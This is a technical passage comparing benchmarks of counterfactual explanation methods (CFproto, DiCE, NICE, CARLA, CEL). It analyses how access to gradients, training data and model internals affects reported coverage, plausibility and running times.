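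Suppose the prototype for the refused applicant is an approved record with income 4 and savings 3. The search starts at income 2 and savings 1 and moves straight toward this record, raising both features equally, until the decision flips at about income 3.14 and savings 2.14. Because the record sets the direction and the model is used only to decide where to stop, the search doesn't take into account that income matters two and a half times as much as savings. The counterfactual is therefore a little farther from the applicant than necessary (1.62 units in a straight line, against 1.49 for the nearest point on the boundary).

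Van Looveren and Klaise tested this on a breast cancer dataset with 569 records and 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They trained a small neural network on 550 records and generated five counterfactuals for each of the other 19. All three versions of the search had access to the network's gradients, so I calculated the model calls in the column below. They are the calls each version would need without gradients, at two per feature per step for the versions that keep L_pred.

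| Loss | Steps | Time with gradients | Calls without gradients | IM1 | IM2 (×10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,752 | 2.68 s | about 165,000 | 2.07 | 7.65 |
| Plain + L_proto | 253 | 0.35 s | about 15,000 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| L_proto without L_pred | 182 | 0.22 s | 182 | 0.88 | 1.41 |

Without gradients, the plain search would need about 900 times as many calls as the search that drops L_pred, because it takes 15 times as many steps and each step needs 60 calls instead of one. The prototype search also needs the model to label the 550 training records first, but this adds only about six calls for each of the 95 counterfactuals.

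The prototype search was also 12 times faster than the plain search when both had gradients. A bank that owns its network, and so has its gradients, could therefore benefit from training data too.

Brughmans and colleagues attribute CFproto's speed to faster convergence, but that explains only the fall from 165,000 calls to 15,000. The rest of the reduction comes from dropping L_pred. They probably kept L_pred in the NICE benchmark, since they write that gradients would have made CFproto faster, and a search without L_pred doesn't use the model's gradients. If so, CFproto can run faster than its 19-second average on the neural network, even without gradients.

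The digit images gave similar results. With gradients, the plain search averaged 13.06 seconds and the search without L_pred averaged 1.93 seconds. Without gradients, dropping L_pred cut the time for 100 steps from 54.64 seconds to 0.53, making it about 100 times faster. A variant that also penalises poor reconstruction by an autoencoder took 0.72 seconds, about 76 times faster than the plain loss.

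### Quality of the prototype counterfactuals

IM1 and IM2 in the table are measures of plausibility that Van Looveren and Klaise designed, and lower is better for both. IM1 is the counterfactual's reconstruction error under an autoencoder trained on its new class, divided by its error under one trained on its original class. A value below 1 means that the counterfactual looks more like the new class than the original one. IM2 measures how much the counterfactual's reconstruction by the new class's autoencoder differs from its reconstruction by an autoencoder trained on all the data.

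Prototypes improved both measures on both datasets. For the digits, IM1 fell from 1.56 with the plain loss to 1.10 without L_pred. In one example, the plain search changed a 2 so that the network no longer classified it as a 2, but it still looked like one. The prototype searches produced a clear 0. However, the plain search gave the sparsest counterfactuals on both datasets.

These measures favour the prototype search because they reward resemblance to training examples of the new class, and L_proto pulls the input towards such examples. The improvement is also relative to a weak baseline. In the NICE benchmark by Brughmans and colleagues, CFproto ranked last of the ten algorithms on both IM1 and IM2 for the neural network. This is partly because it found no counterfactual for 23% of inputs, but GeCo failed on about half and still ranked higher.

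### Numerical gradients as a substitute

When a benchmark withholds gradients, estimating them numerically is the option that least changes the methods that use them. Alibi's *Counterfactual Instances*, a guide to one of the methods in the open-source library that also contains CFproto, describes running the same method with exact or estimated gradients. The library computes exact gradients if the user supplies a complete TensorFlow network, and estimates them from repeated calls if the user supplies only a function that returns the model's probabilities. The loss is the same in both cases, so on a smooth model the two runs should return nearly the same counterfactual, and the difference in time or calls is the extra computation needed without gradients.

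The numerical version has one extra setting, the size of the nudge. On the loan model, the size hardly matters. Nudging income by as much as 2 units in each direction gives a slope of 0.102, close to the true 0.107. On a decision tree, the size can determine whether the search works. Suppose a tree's score is 0.3 for incomes up to 3.2 and 0.6 above that. For an applicant with income 2, a nudge of 0.1 gives a slope of zero, so the search has no direction to follow. A nudge of 1.5 crosses the threshold and gives a slope of 0.1. A benchmark that runs numerical gradients on a forest should report the nudge size, because coverage may depend on it.

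### Four searches called DiCE

DiCE handles the loss of gradients by switching to a different search. According to the developers' introduction to DiCE, the gradient version minimises a loss and works on networks built with TensorFlow or PyTorch. For other models, including all those built with the popular scikit-learn library, users can choose from three versions that need no gradients:

- The random version changes randomly chosen features and tests whether the decision flips.
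- The genetic version is similar to GeCo, as the developers note in the source code of DiCE.
- The KD-tree version looks up suitable records in the training data, using an index that finds nearby records quickly.

None of these estimates a gradient, so their results are weak evidence of how the gradient version would perform without one. Their access requirements also differ. The KD-tree version needs training records, whereas DiCE's developers say the library can otherwise run without the full dataset.

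Researchers choose different versions of DiCE. *GLANCE* (2024) uses the random version to generate candidate counterfactuals because it found the genetic version too slow and the KD-tree version unable to find low-cost counterfactuals. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) uses the genetic version, which did substantially better in preliminary tests, and calls it simply "DiCE". Both choices may have been right for their purpose, but comparing the two papers' DiCE results would mean comparing random sampling with a genetic algorithm.

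In *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024) compared all three gradient-free versions on XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. They asked for five counterfactuals per input and held some features constant, such as race and sex. The table gives results for Adult, then for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants.

| DiCE version | Time for five counterfactuals | Inputs with a valid counterfactual | Sparsity score (lower is better) |
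|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 s / 0.22 s | 76% / 100% | 5.4 / 1.8 |
| Genetic | 0.68 s / 2.61 s | 76% / 100% | 10.8 / 11.9 |
| KD-tree | 0.41 s / 1.88 s | 76% / 100% | 10.9 / 12.2 |

The random version was the fastest on both datasets, by a factor of up to 12. The KD-tree version found no counterfactual for one fairly typical person in the Adult dataset, because no training record in the other class satisfied the constraints. NICE and WIT avoid this problem in their own benchmark only because that benchmark lets every feature change.

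The sparsity scores may be unreliable. Yuan and colleagues also measured the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest record in the dataset. The KD-tree version returns real records, so its distance should be zero, but they report 8.000 for Adult and 13.000 for German Credit. Those are the numbers of categorical features in the two datasets, so the scoring code may have counted every categorical feature as a mismatch. The same error could have inflated the sparsity scores of the genetic and KD-tree versions. The counterfactuals printed in the paper still show the random version changing fewer features, and the error would not affect the running times.

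### The DiCE version in the NICE benchmark

Brughmans and colleagues write only that they used the "model-agnostic version" of DiCE. They probably ran the random, genetic or KD-tree version, because both of their models came from scikit-learn and DiCE offers only these three for scikit-learn models.

The NICE benchmark is unlikely to have used the KD-tree version of DiCE. That version returns real records, which did very well on plausibility in the benchmark, but DiCE ranked last of all ten algorithms on both models for distance to the five nearest training records. The random version fits the results better than the genetic version, because DiCE ranked fairly well on sparsity, while GeCo, which resembles the genetic version, ranked last.

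The average time of 131 seconds is harder to explain, since none of the three versions took more than three seconds in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues. A few very long searches or an older release of the library could account for it. But if DiCE was sampling at random, none of that time was spent estimating gradients. Brughmans and colleagues argue that numerical gradients are a bottleneck, and the digit experiment confirms this, but their DiCE result may not be an example.

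### A local surrogate in place of the model

Another substitute is to explain a simpler model that imitates the real one near the input. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) did this in a benchmark of 11 counterfactual methods, but otherwise gave each method the access it was designed to use. Six methods used gradients, four used only the model's outputs, and one, AR, used the coefficients of a linear model.

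AR (actionable recourse) uses a linear model's coefficients and an integer-programming solver to find the easiest permitted set of changes that flips the model's decision. A neural network has no such coefficients, so Pawelczyk and colleagues ran LIME on the network for each input and gave AR the coefficients of the resulting linear model. They call the combination AR-LIME.

The solver's answer is correct for the surrogate but may be wrong for the network. In the loan example, a linear surrogate at the applicant's position predicts approval at an income of about 3.78, which happens to be correct for the bank's model. But if that model had half the slope above an income of 3, the score at 3.78 would be only 0.46 and the bank would still refuse.

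Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how often each method's counterfactual really flipped the decision:

| Dataset | AR, logistic regression | AR-LIME, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 52% | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 7% |
| COMPAS | 0% | 53% |

Give Me Some Credit contains borrowers who may run into financial distress, and COMPAS contains criminal defendants with predictions of reoffending.

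On the first two datasets, coverage is much lower with the surrogate, but the explained model also changed from logistic regression to a neural network, so the two effects cannot be separated. Running AR-LIME on the logistic regression as well would have separated them, because its coverage could then be compared directly with AR's coverage using the true coefficients.

On COMPAS, AR had the exact coefficients and never succeeded, so something besides access affects its results. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the smallest set of changes often failed to flip the decision, so they used AR to generate 150 candidates per input and searched among those. With the exact coefficients of a linear model, the smallest set of changes should work the first time. The frequent failures could come from a problem in how the benchmark connected AR to the models, in which case even the 52% on Adult may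 understate what AR can do.

### Leaving the method out

The simplest response is to exclude a method that lacks the access it needs. Pawelczyk and colleagues excluded methods based on causal models because these usually need the true causal graph (a map of which features influence which others), which users rarely have. *GLANCE* used a black-box setting, where gradients are unavailable, so it excluded the gradient version of DiCE.

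Excluding a method ensures that it is not blamed for the performance of a replacement, but readers may mistake the best of the remaining methods for the best available. For comparing search strategies on a smooth model, numerical gradients seem preferable to exclusion. For forests, they remove most of what makes the method work, so exclusion is arguably fairer.

### A thousandfold gap between two DiCE timings

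CARLA ran DiCE with gradients, and on Adult with a neural network it took 0.13 seconds per counterfactual. The NICE benchmark's average for DiCE on neural networks, without gradients, is about a thousand times longer. It would be easy to read this as the price of withholding gradients, but nearly everything else differed too:

- **Datasets.** The NICE figure is an average over 40 datasets with up to 168 features. The CARLA figure is for one dataset, which had 20 columns after Pawelczyk and colleagues reduced every categorical feature to two values.
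- **Hardware.** Brughmans and colleagues used one processor core on an Amazon server, and Pawelczyk and colleagues used a laptop-class processor.
- **Settings.** Pawelczyk and colleagues requested one counterfactual per input, tuned DiCE's weights by trying many combinations, and explained only unfavourable decisions. Brughmans and colleagues explained a random sample of test records and do not report DiCE's settings.
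- **Code.** The gradient version and the gradient-free versions are different algorithms, and the networks came from different software libraries.

A calculation also suggests that gradients cannot explain the whole gap. With 20 columns, numerical gradients take 40 model calls per step. Even if each call took as long as a complete gradient step, which is pessimistic, the time would rise only from 0.13 to about 5 seconds. The other differences would have to account for the remaining factor of about 25.

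Gradients do not guarantee a fast search either. In the example runs that accompany DiCE's introduction, the gradient version took 93 seconds to find four counterfactuals for a TensorFlow network trained on Adult, and about 9 seconds for a PyTorch network. The random version found two counterfactuals for a random forest in under half a second. DiCE's developers warn that the gradient version can be slower because it optimises a loss instead of sampling points, and that it runs much more slowly in TensorFlow 2 than in TensorFlow 1. The choice of software alone can therefore change the gradient version's running time by about as much as numerical gradients would on a small table.

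CARLA's other results on Adult show the same pattern. The gradient method of Wachter and colleagues took 0.03 seconds on logistic regression but 15.72 seconds on the neural network, where it succeeded for only half the inputs. Growing Spheres, which samples points around the input and needs only labels, took 0.01 seconds on both models and always succeeded. But on the neural network, it proposed an average of 3.8 unnecessary feature changes, compared with 0.5 for DiCE.

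## A 2021 benchmark that let ten algorithms keep different access

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, compared ten counterfactual algorithms and let each one keep the access it normally uses. Martens also co-wrote the NICE benchmark, which instead limited every method to output scores. Some of the ten algorithms use the network's weights, some use the training data and some use both, so most differences in their results have several possible causes. The exception is the difference between two versions of one method, one run with the network's gradients and one without.

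### What the benchmark held equal

The benchmark covers 22 public datasets. Nine have only numerical features, eight have only categorical features, and five mix the two. For each dataset, Mazzine and Martens trained one neural network with a single hidden layer and had every algorithm explain it. All the algorithms also received the same processed data, which matters because rescaling a feature changes every distance that involves it. For categorical features, the researchers used one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature such as marital status with one column per category. A married person has a 1 in the "married" column and a 0 in the others.

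The benchmark drew up to 100 records from each class, 3,925 in total, and took one counterfactual per record from each algorithm at its default settings. Small datasets had too few test records, so the benchmark also used their validation and training records. For Iris, this meant using all 150 flowers in the dataset.

The nine metrics are coverage, sparsity, three distances, repeatability, running time and two tests of realism. A realistic counterfactual keeps every numerical feature within the range found in the dataset and gives every categorical feature exactly one category. Three datasets have extra rules. In the breast cancer data, for example, the area of a cell nucleus must match its radius. As in the NICE benchmark, an algorithm that fails to find a counterfactual for a record gets the worst rank for that record.

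### What the benchmark left unequal

Mazzine and Martens also recorded what access to data and the model each algorithm needs. The table shows these requirements alongside the average coverage ranks over all datasets, where lower is better.

| Algorithm | Search | Training data | Model internals | Coverage rank | Coverage rank, realistic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADEX | gradient | not required | required | 3.8 | 3.7 |
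| Growing Spheres | sampling | optional | not required | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| ALIBICNOGRAD | estimated gradient | required | not used | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| SEDC | substituting averages | required | not required | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| SynAS | gradient | required | required | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| DiCE | gradient | optional | required | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| ALIBIC | gradient | required | used | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| LORE | genetic | required | not required | 6.6 | 5.6 |
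| MACE | logic solver | required | required | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| ML-Explain | gradient | not required | required | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The ten algorithms are really nine methods, because ALIBIC and ALIBICNOGRAD are two versions of the same one.

### The same method with exact and estimated gradients

ALIBIC is probably CFproto, the method of Van Looveren and Klaise, since it has the same L1 and L2 penalties and an autoencoder term. ALIBIC calculates gradients from the network's weights, while ALIBICNOGRAD estimates them from the network's outputs. Each cell below gives the result with exact gradients, then with estimated ones.

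| Measure | Numerical data | Categorical data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rank | 4.6 / 4.6 | 6.8 / 6.4 | 6.6 / 4.3 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) rank | 3.8 / 3.7 | 7.0 / 6.5 | 6.6 / 3.9 |
| Same counterfactual in two runs | 92% / 18% | 52% / 68% | 24% / 30% |
| Standard deviation of running time | 1.99 s / 13.10 s | 15.18 s / 15.08 s | not reported |

On numerical data, estimating the gradients did not make the counterfactuals worse. Among realistic counterfactuals, the mean L2 distance was 1.26 with exact gradients and 1.27 with estimated ones. These means include only the records each version solved, but the ranks, which also count failures, are almost identical too.

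Repeatability fell from 92% to 18%. Mazzine and Martens ran each algorithm twice and required the two counterfactuals to match exactly, so even a difference in the fifth decimal place counted as a mismatch. Many of the mismatches may be tiny. Estimating a gradient involves dividing by a small change in the input, which magnifies rounding errors. With changes of 0.001 in each direction, an error of 0.0000001 in the score difference becomes an error of 0.00005 in the slope. Rounding can vary between runs when many processor cores share the work, and the benchmark ran on machines with around 50 cores.

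Neither version lets the user set a random seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices. A seed might not have helped much anyway. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto*, a later version of what is probably the same routine, starts each search at the input and makes no random choices during it. If the benchmarked version worked the same way, the remaining variation would have to come from the computation.

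The stability scores for categories are harder to trust. Mazzine and Martens's printed formula adds up the differences between the two counterfactuals and checks whether the total is zero. If the first run changes a person's marital status to "married" and the second changes it to "divorced", one column differs by +1 and another by −1. These sum to zero, so the runs count as identical. If the benchmark's code follows the printed formula, it may overstate stability on categorical and mixed data.

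Mazzine and Martens report standard deviations for running time but no averages. On numerical data, the standard deviation was about 6.5 times as large without gradients. These running times also tended to rise with the number of features, as expected, since each gradient estimate takes two model calls per feature and the datasets range from 4 to 617 features. Some of this time may be avoidable, because the version without gradients in Seldon's code estimates the gradient at two points in every step but uses only one of the estimates to move.

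On mixed data, the version without gradients did much better, with a coverage rank of 4.3 against 6.6 and a sparsity rank of 3.6 against 6.5. Exact gradients should not make a search this much worse, so the two versions probably also differ in how they handle categories. Seldon's code represents each category as a number during the search. Given the network, it passes the gradient through the conversion from numbers back to categories. Given only the network's outputs, it changes each number by 0.001 and converts the result back to a category before calling the model. This rarely changes the category, so the estimated slope is usually zero, as it is for a decision tree. The search would then mostly leave categories alone and change the numerical features, which would explain its better sparsity.

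Comparing the pair therefore isolates the effect of gradient access fairly well only on numerical data. On that data, exact gradients made the results more repeatable and the running times more predictable, but did not bring the counterfactuals closer to the input.

### Training data and realistic counterfactuals

Training data could help an algorithm stay within realistic values, and the benchmark partly supports this. On numerical datasets, Mazzine and Martens found that SEDC, DiCE, Growing Spheres and both versions of ALIBIC were slightly better than the rest at finding realistic counterfactuals. All of these used the training data, and their coverage ranks ran from 4.2 to 4.9, compared with 5.2 for CADEX, which uses no data. But SynAS, MACE and LORE also used the data and ranked between 6.0 and 6.7, so Mazzine and Martens do not see a clear trend.

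SEDC ranked best, with realistic counterfactuals for 981 of the 1,598 numerical records (61%), partly because of how realism was defined. SEDC replaces feature values with averages, which always lie between the smallest and largest values in the data, so any feature it changes passes the range test. It can still break the extra rules, since the average area of a set of circles does not match their average radius.

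CADEX, which uses the model's weights but no data, had the best coverage across all 22 datasets. It found a valid counterfactual for 3,549 of the 3,925 records (90%) and a realistic one for 2,576 (65.6%). No other algorithm found realistic counterfactuals for more than 33% of the records.

| Data | Records | CADEX, valid | CADEX, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 1,598 | 1,443 | 670 |
| Categorical | 1,327 | 1,309 | 1,309 |
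| Mixed | 1,000 | 797 | 597 |

CADEX's lead in realistic coverage comes entirely from the datasets with categorical features. On mixed data it found 597 realistic counterfactuals, while second-place SEDC found 114. On numerical data it was well behind SEDC. Its realistic counterfactuals were far from the original records, with a mean L2 distance of 4.54 against 1.5 for ALIBICNOGRAD. However, CADEX may have solved harder cases that ALIBICNOGRAD missed.

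### Why the ranking does not measure the value of access

CADEX came first on coverage and ML-Explain came last, although both have the same access and both use gradient searches. Something else must explain the gap, so CADEX's success doesn't show that weights are more useful than training data. Software may be the cause, since ML-Explain's code requires PyTorch and the benchmark's networks were in TensorFlow. The researchers presumably had to convert either the networks or the code.

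How the algorithms handle categories explains more of the ranking than their access does. Growing Spheres, SEDC and ML-Explain treat one-hot columns as ordinary numbers, so they can return a counterfactual in which a person is 0.4 married and 0.3 divorced. They tied for last place on realistic categorical counterfactuals, although two of them had data and the third had the weights. All 1,309 categorical counterfactuals that CADEX found were realistic, so its code must keep the one-hot encoding valid.

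Treating categories as numbers also distorts the distance results. Growing Spheres had the shortest mean L2 distance on categorical data, 0.48, with LORE second at 1.51. Replacing one category with another changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is a distance of 1.41. Even if a feature has only one column, a complete change has a distance of 1, so a mean of 0.48 is possible only if many of the changes were fractional.

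The algorithms also differ in their default settings. Mazzine and Martens acknowledge that poor tuning or faulty implementations could explain some of the low coverage. Algorithms that use training data often have extra loss terms whose weights must be chosen, so default settings may suit them less well than they suit CADEX, which ran without such terms.

Mazzine and Martens also tried to find out when each kind of algorithm works best. They grouped the algorithms by search strategy, data access or model access, and trained decision trees to predict the winner from properties of the dataset, the model and the record. For distance on realistic categorical counterfactuals, the tree for search strategy split first on the number of training records, which separated the heuristic methods from the gradient-based ones. They suggest that heuristic methods depend more on having many records. However,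 the heuristic group consists of Growing Spheres, SEDC and LORE, and the first two almost never produce realistic categories, so the tree may mainly show when LORE does well.

A researcher could isolate the effect of training data by running the same algorithm with and without the data. DiCE and Growing Spheres would both be suitable because they treat the data as optional, but Mazzine and Martens ran each in only one form. Every algorithm in the benchmark also had access to the model's weights, the training data or both, while many outside auditors have neither. *A model-agnostic and data-independent tabu search algorithm to generate counterfactuals* (Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira, Sörensen and Martens, 2024) later introduced an algorithm that needs neither.

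### Access in the paper and access in the code

It can be hard to say what access a method has. Growing Spheres needs no data according to its original paper, but Mazzine and Martens report in a footnote that the example code uses both training and test data. In the benchmark, they supplied only the training data. The name "Growing Spheres" could therefore refer to a method with any of these three levels of access, and a reader of the original paper would expect it to use no data.

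Mazzine and Martens list training data as required for SEDC, but explain in another footnote that the code takes only the mean of each feature, not the dataset. For ISOLET, a speech dataset with 617 features, that means 617 numbers instead of the about 2.9 million in the full training set. A bank that refuses to share customer records might well agree to share averages, so marking training data as "required" in both cases hides a difference that matters to users.

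Even classifications of the model access an algorithm needs can conflict. Mazzine and Martens list MACE as requiring the model's internals, but the NICE paper, which Martens also co-wrote, lists it as model-agnostic.

The benchmark's software does not restrict which of the supplied inputs each algorithm uses. According to PyPI's *Universal Counterfactual Benchmark Framework*, the page for the package's August 2022 release, the package provides the complete TensorFlow model, the training data and the test data for every record to be explained. This makes it easy to add new algorithms, but an algorithm could use the test data without anyone being able to tell from its scores.

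An algorithm can also receive data that have no effect on its results. Mazzine and Martens list training data as required for ALIBIC, and Seldon's code accepts them in a preparation step. But by default the code gives the prototype and autoencoder terms a weight of zero, so if every feature is numerical, the training data do not influence the search. Mazzine and Martens describe ALIBIC as using an autoencoder, so they may have turned that term on. If they did not, ALIBIC's results on numerical data are not evidence that training data help, even though Mazzine and Martens count it among the data-using algorithms that did slightly better.

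## The CEL benchmark of 2026: prior training and access to the scoring model

Furman and colleagues published CEL, a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, in July 2026. Like Mazzine and Martens, they let each method keep the access to training data and model outputs it was designed for, but they control the rest of the experiment more tightly. One method, PPCEF, searches for counterfactuals using the same kind of model that CEL uses to score plausibility. PPCEF and several other methods also need a model to be trained before they can produce their first explanation, and it is unclear whether the published running times include that training.

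### Shared data and classifiers, native access

CEL contains 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for regression (predicting a number). Furman and colleagues divide each dataset into five parts and use each part in turn as the test set, training on the other four. All the methods explain the same models and receive the same preprocessed data, with numerical features scaled from 0 to 1. For the classification datasets, the models are a logistic regression and a neural network. In classification, each method must explain the test records that the model does not put in a chosen target class. In regression, it must raise the prediction by 20% of the variable's range.

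Furman and colleagues write that these identical conditions isolate the differences between methods from confounding factors. Access is a confounding factor that remains. Counterfactuals' *API Reference*, the documentation of CEL's code, describes an interface through which every method receives the complete model as a PyTorch network. The training data and a generative model (one that has learned what typical records look like) are optional inputs, so each method takes whatever it was designed to use. The seven methods in the main comparison differ considerably:

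| Method | Search | Help besides the classifier | Result in CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADEX | gradient | none needed | closest counterfactuals |
| DiCE | minimises a loss | none needed | fewest features changed |
| CEGP | minimises a loss | prototypes from training data | second on sparsity, slowest |
| PPCEF | gradient | a trained flow | consistent validity, high plausibility |
| CCHVAE | samples from a generative model | a trained autoencoder | consistent validity, high plausibility, fastest |
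| Artelt | solves convex problems | a simpler density model | most variable validity |
| SACE | adapts past cases | training records | most distant counterfactuals |

CEGP is another name for CFproto, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise.

Some of these results depend more on what a method optimises than on what it has access to. PPCEF has access to the same gradients as CADEX, and to a flow as well, but its counterfactuals are farther from the input because it also optimises for more typical records.

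The regression results are easier to connect to access. CEL compared two methods for regression, and they reached similar accuracy. Wachter's method, which follows the explained model's gradients, took 7.4 seconds, while CEARM took 69.5. CEARM uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial point from a statistical model of the earlier trials and needs only the explained model's outputs. Furman and colleagues call Wachter's method the clear choice for regression, which is sound advice for users who have the gradients. Users without them could run CEARM unchanged but would have to estimate gradients for Wachter's method, and CEL did not time Wachter's method with estimated gradients.

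CEL also does not test decision forests, so the gradient methods always have a useful gradient to follow. Furman and colleagues average the classification results over the logistic regression and the neural network. This can hide large differences between the two models, since Wachter's method was about 500 times slower on the neural network in the CARLA benchmark.

### One flow that guides and scores

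CEL scores plausibility with a masked autoregressive flow. This normalizing flow estimates how likely each feature value is given the values before it, and combines the results into a density for the whole record. A high density means many similar records exist.

PPCEF uses such a flow while it searches. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, define its loss as

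loss = distance + λ × (validity term + plausibility term)

validity term = max(0.5 + ε − p_target, 0)

plausibility term = max(δ − density, 0)

Here p_target is the model's probability for the desired class, ε is a small margin, and the density is the flow's estimate for records of that class. The threshold δ comes from the median density of the training records. Because λ is large, the search has to satisfy both terms before it can shorten the distance.

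An income of 3.6 satisfies the validity term for the refused loan applicant, apart from the tiny margin. Suppose the flow gives this point a density of 0.02 among approved applicants and δ is 0.05. The plausibility term is then 0.03, and the search continues towards more typical approved applicants. It might end at an income of 3.8 and savings of 1.6, where the density reaches 0.05. That point is 1.90 units from the applicant, while the first point is 1.6 units away.

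CEL very probably scores PPCEF with the same fitted flow that guides it. Furman and colleagues describe fitting one density estimator per fold, after training the classifier, and they use the masked autoregressive flow both for evaluation and for the methods that need a density. Their example code for the library trains one flow and passes it to both PPCEF and the scoring module. The benchmark's own scripts could in principle work differently.

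The example also gives PPCEF and the scoring module the same plausibility threshold, so PPCEF's penalty disappears at the density that the scoring module uses as its cut-off. The program sets this threshold at the 25th percentile of the test records' densities, then uses PPCEF to explain those records.

PPCEF has a legitimate advantage because it optimises the property that the benchmark measures, but sharing a flow with the benchmark also lets it exploit the flow's mistakes. Suppose the flow wrongly assigns a high density to people with a high income and negative savings, although no such person is in the data. PPCEF's gradient search can drift into that region and score well, whereas SACE would end up there only by accident. Scoring with a second flow, trained on different records, would remove much of the benefit of exploiting these mistakes and still reward PPCEF for aiming at plausible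 records.

The shared flow cannot account for all of PPCEF's success, though. CCHVAE also achieved a high density, using its own autoencoder instead of the flow. PPCEF does not try to maximise the density, since its penalty stops at δ, so another method can score higher.

The winner seems to depend on the measure. Furman and colleagues credit SACE with "the strongest manifold adherence" in their conclusion, but they name PPCEF and CCHVAE as the methods with high density. Elsewhere, they equate manifold adherence with a low local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. If they mean the same thing in the conclusion, SACE, which starts from real cases, wins on the outlier measure, while PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use generative models, score better under the flow.

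Two of CEL's four authors, Furman and Maciej Zięba, also developed PPCEF, and the documentation page *PPCEF* calls it the library's "flagship method". They also cite the PPCEF paper as their reason for choosing this flow for scoring. These connections are a good reason to report the outlier scores as prominently as the density, though they don't make the benchmark wrong.

### How NICE fared on measures it did not optimise

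Brughmans and colleagues had a similar problem in the NICE benchmark, where the autoencoder measure favours NICE (plaus), so they also ranked all ten algorithms on other measures. The table gives average ranks for the neural network, then for the forest. Lower ranks are better.

| Measure | NICE (none) | WIT | NICE (plaus) | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 3.10 / 2.91 | 3.11 / 2.93 | 3.27 / 2.88 | 6.61 / 6.43 |
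| IM1 | 3.49 / 3.49 | 3.57 / 3.51 | 3.89 / 3.94 | 4.62 / 4.14 |
| IM2 | 2.46 / 2.39 | 2.54 / 2.43 | 3.75 / 3.55 | 4.55 / 4.31 |
| Distance to five nearest records | 1.92 / 1.77 | 1.96 / 1.81 | 2.76 / 2.54 | 6.92 / 6.76 |

By autoencoder error, its own measure, NICE (plaus) ranked close behind NICE (none) on the network and level with it on the forest. On the other three measures it trailed NICE (none) by 0.4 to 1.3 ranks, well above the 0.151 needed for significance. It still came third on all three, so its lead over the methods that build new records was not due to the autoencoder measure. The choice of measure mattered more for DiCE, which on the network ranked ninth of ten by autoencoder error, fourth by IM2, and last by distance to real records.

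The replacement measures have biases too. IM1 and IM2 also rely on autoencoders. According to an overview by DFKI, a German AI research centre, small changes to an input can affect an autoencoder's reconstructions, and the quality of those reconstructions may vary between classes. Distance to the nearest records favours NICE (none) and WIT because both return a training record, whose nearest neighbour is normally itself, at a distance of zero.

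The benchmark contains an even simpler example of the same bias. To find the nearest record, NICE divides each difference by the feature's range, while WIT divides it by the feature's standard deviation. When Brughmans and colleagues ranked the methods by proximity on the network, NICE (none) ranked ahead of WIT with distances scaled by range (5.10 against 5.34), but WIT ranked ahead with distances scaled by standard deviation (4.96 against 5.37).

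Using several measures is therefore more informative than searching for one neutral measure, particularly if no method in the comparison optimises them directly. CEL's library already includes two candidates, the local outlier factor and the isolation forest, which flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. DFKI lists both among the standard checks. Both can be computed without the flow, but they would probably give better scores to methods that return or adapt real cases.

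### What the running times count

CCHVAE was the fastest of the seven methods in CEL's main comparison, at 11.70 seconds on average, and CEGP was the slowest, at 474.4 seconds. The paper's conclusion gives a range that starts at "under 1s", for Wachter's method. Both statements can be true because the main comparison did not include Wachter's method.

Furman and colleagues do not say whether these times are per explanation or per run over a whole test set, but a whole run is more likely. Adult has 32,561 records in CEL, so a fifth of it contains about 4,900 people whose income is below the threshold. If each explanation took 474.4 seconds, CEGP would need almost four weeks for one fold and one model, and about nine months for all ten combinations. If a whole run took 474.4 seconds, each explanation would take about 0.1 seconds, much closer to the 0.2 to 0.35 seconds that Van Looveren and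 Klaise measured for their prototype searches with gradients. The calculation is rough because 474.4 seconds is an average over datasets and the library lets users cap the number of records.

The unit matters most for PPCEF, which explains a batch of inputs at once. The library's developers have disabled the instruction that would stop PPCEF early, so it runs the same fixed number of steps for one applicant as for a full batch. If a batch of 128 takes 20 seconds, a benchmark could report 0.16 seconds per explanation, but a single applicant would still wait roughly 20 seconds. This may be why Wielopolski and colleagues describe PPCEF as orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, while the library's documentation lists it as slower than simple optimisation.

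The times leave out prior training if the clock starts only when the search for counterfactuals begins. CCHVAE uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses records into short codes and turns codes back into records. The method samples codes at growing distances from the input's code, 300 at a time by default, until one produces a record with the desired class. According to *CCHVAE*, the library's page on the method, the code trains the autoencoder when the user creates the CCHVAE object and searches for counterfactuals in a separate call. An example from CARLA, which has its own version of the method, also shows training messages before the benchmark begins.

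PPCEF's flow is even easier to overlook, because CEL needs it for scoring anyway and PPCEF therefore adds no training to the benchmark. According to *Running Pipelines*, another page of CEL's documentation, an experiment first trains or loads the models, then generates the counterfactuals, and then computes the metrics. A bank that wants to use PPCEF would have to train the flow itself.

A table in the documentation, under *Counterfactual Methods*, also rates CCHVAE as "Slow", Wachter's method as "Fast" and PPCEF as "Medium". CCHVAE is the fastest method in the paper. The table could be counting the time needed to train its autoencoder, or the ratings may just be rough.

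CCHVAE's lead over CEGP probably holds whether or not the reported times include training. The gap is 462.7 seconds, so if the times exclude training, CCHVAE would still be ahead after a single run unless its autoencoder took nearly eight minutes to train. That seems unlikely for most of these datasets with the default of five passes through the data. CCHVAE's lead over CADEX, the second fastest, is less certain because the gap is smaller and training time could reverse it.

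### How a generator replaces the search

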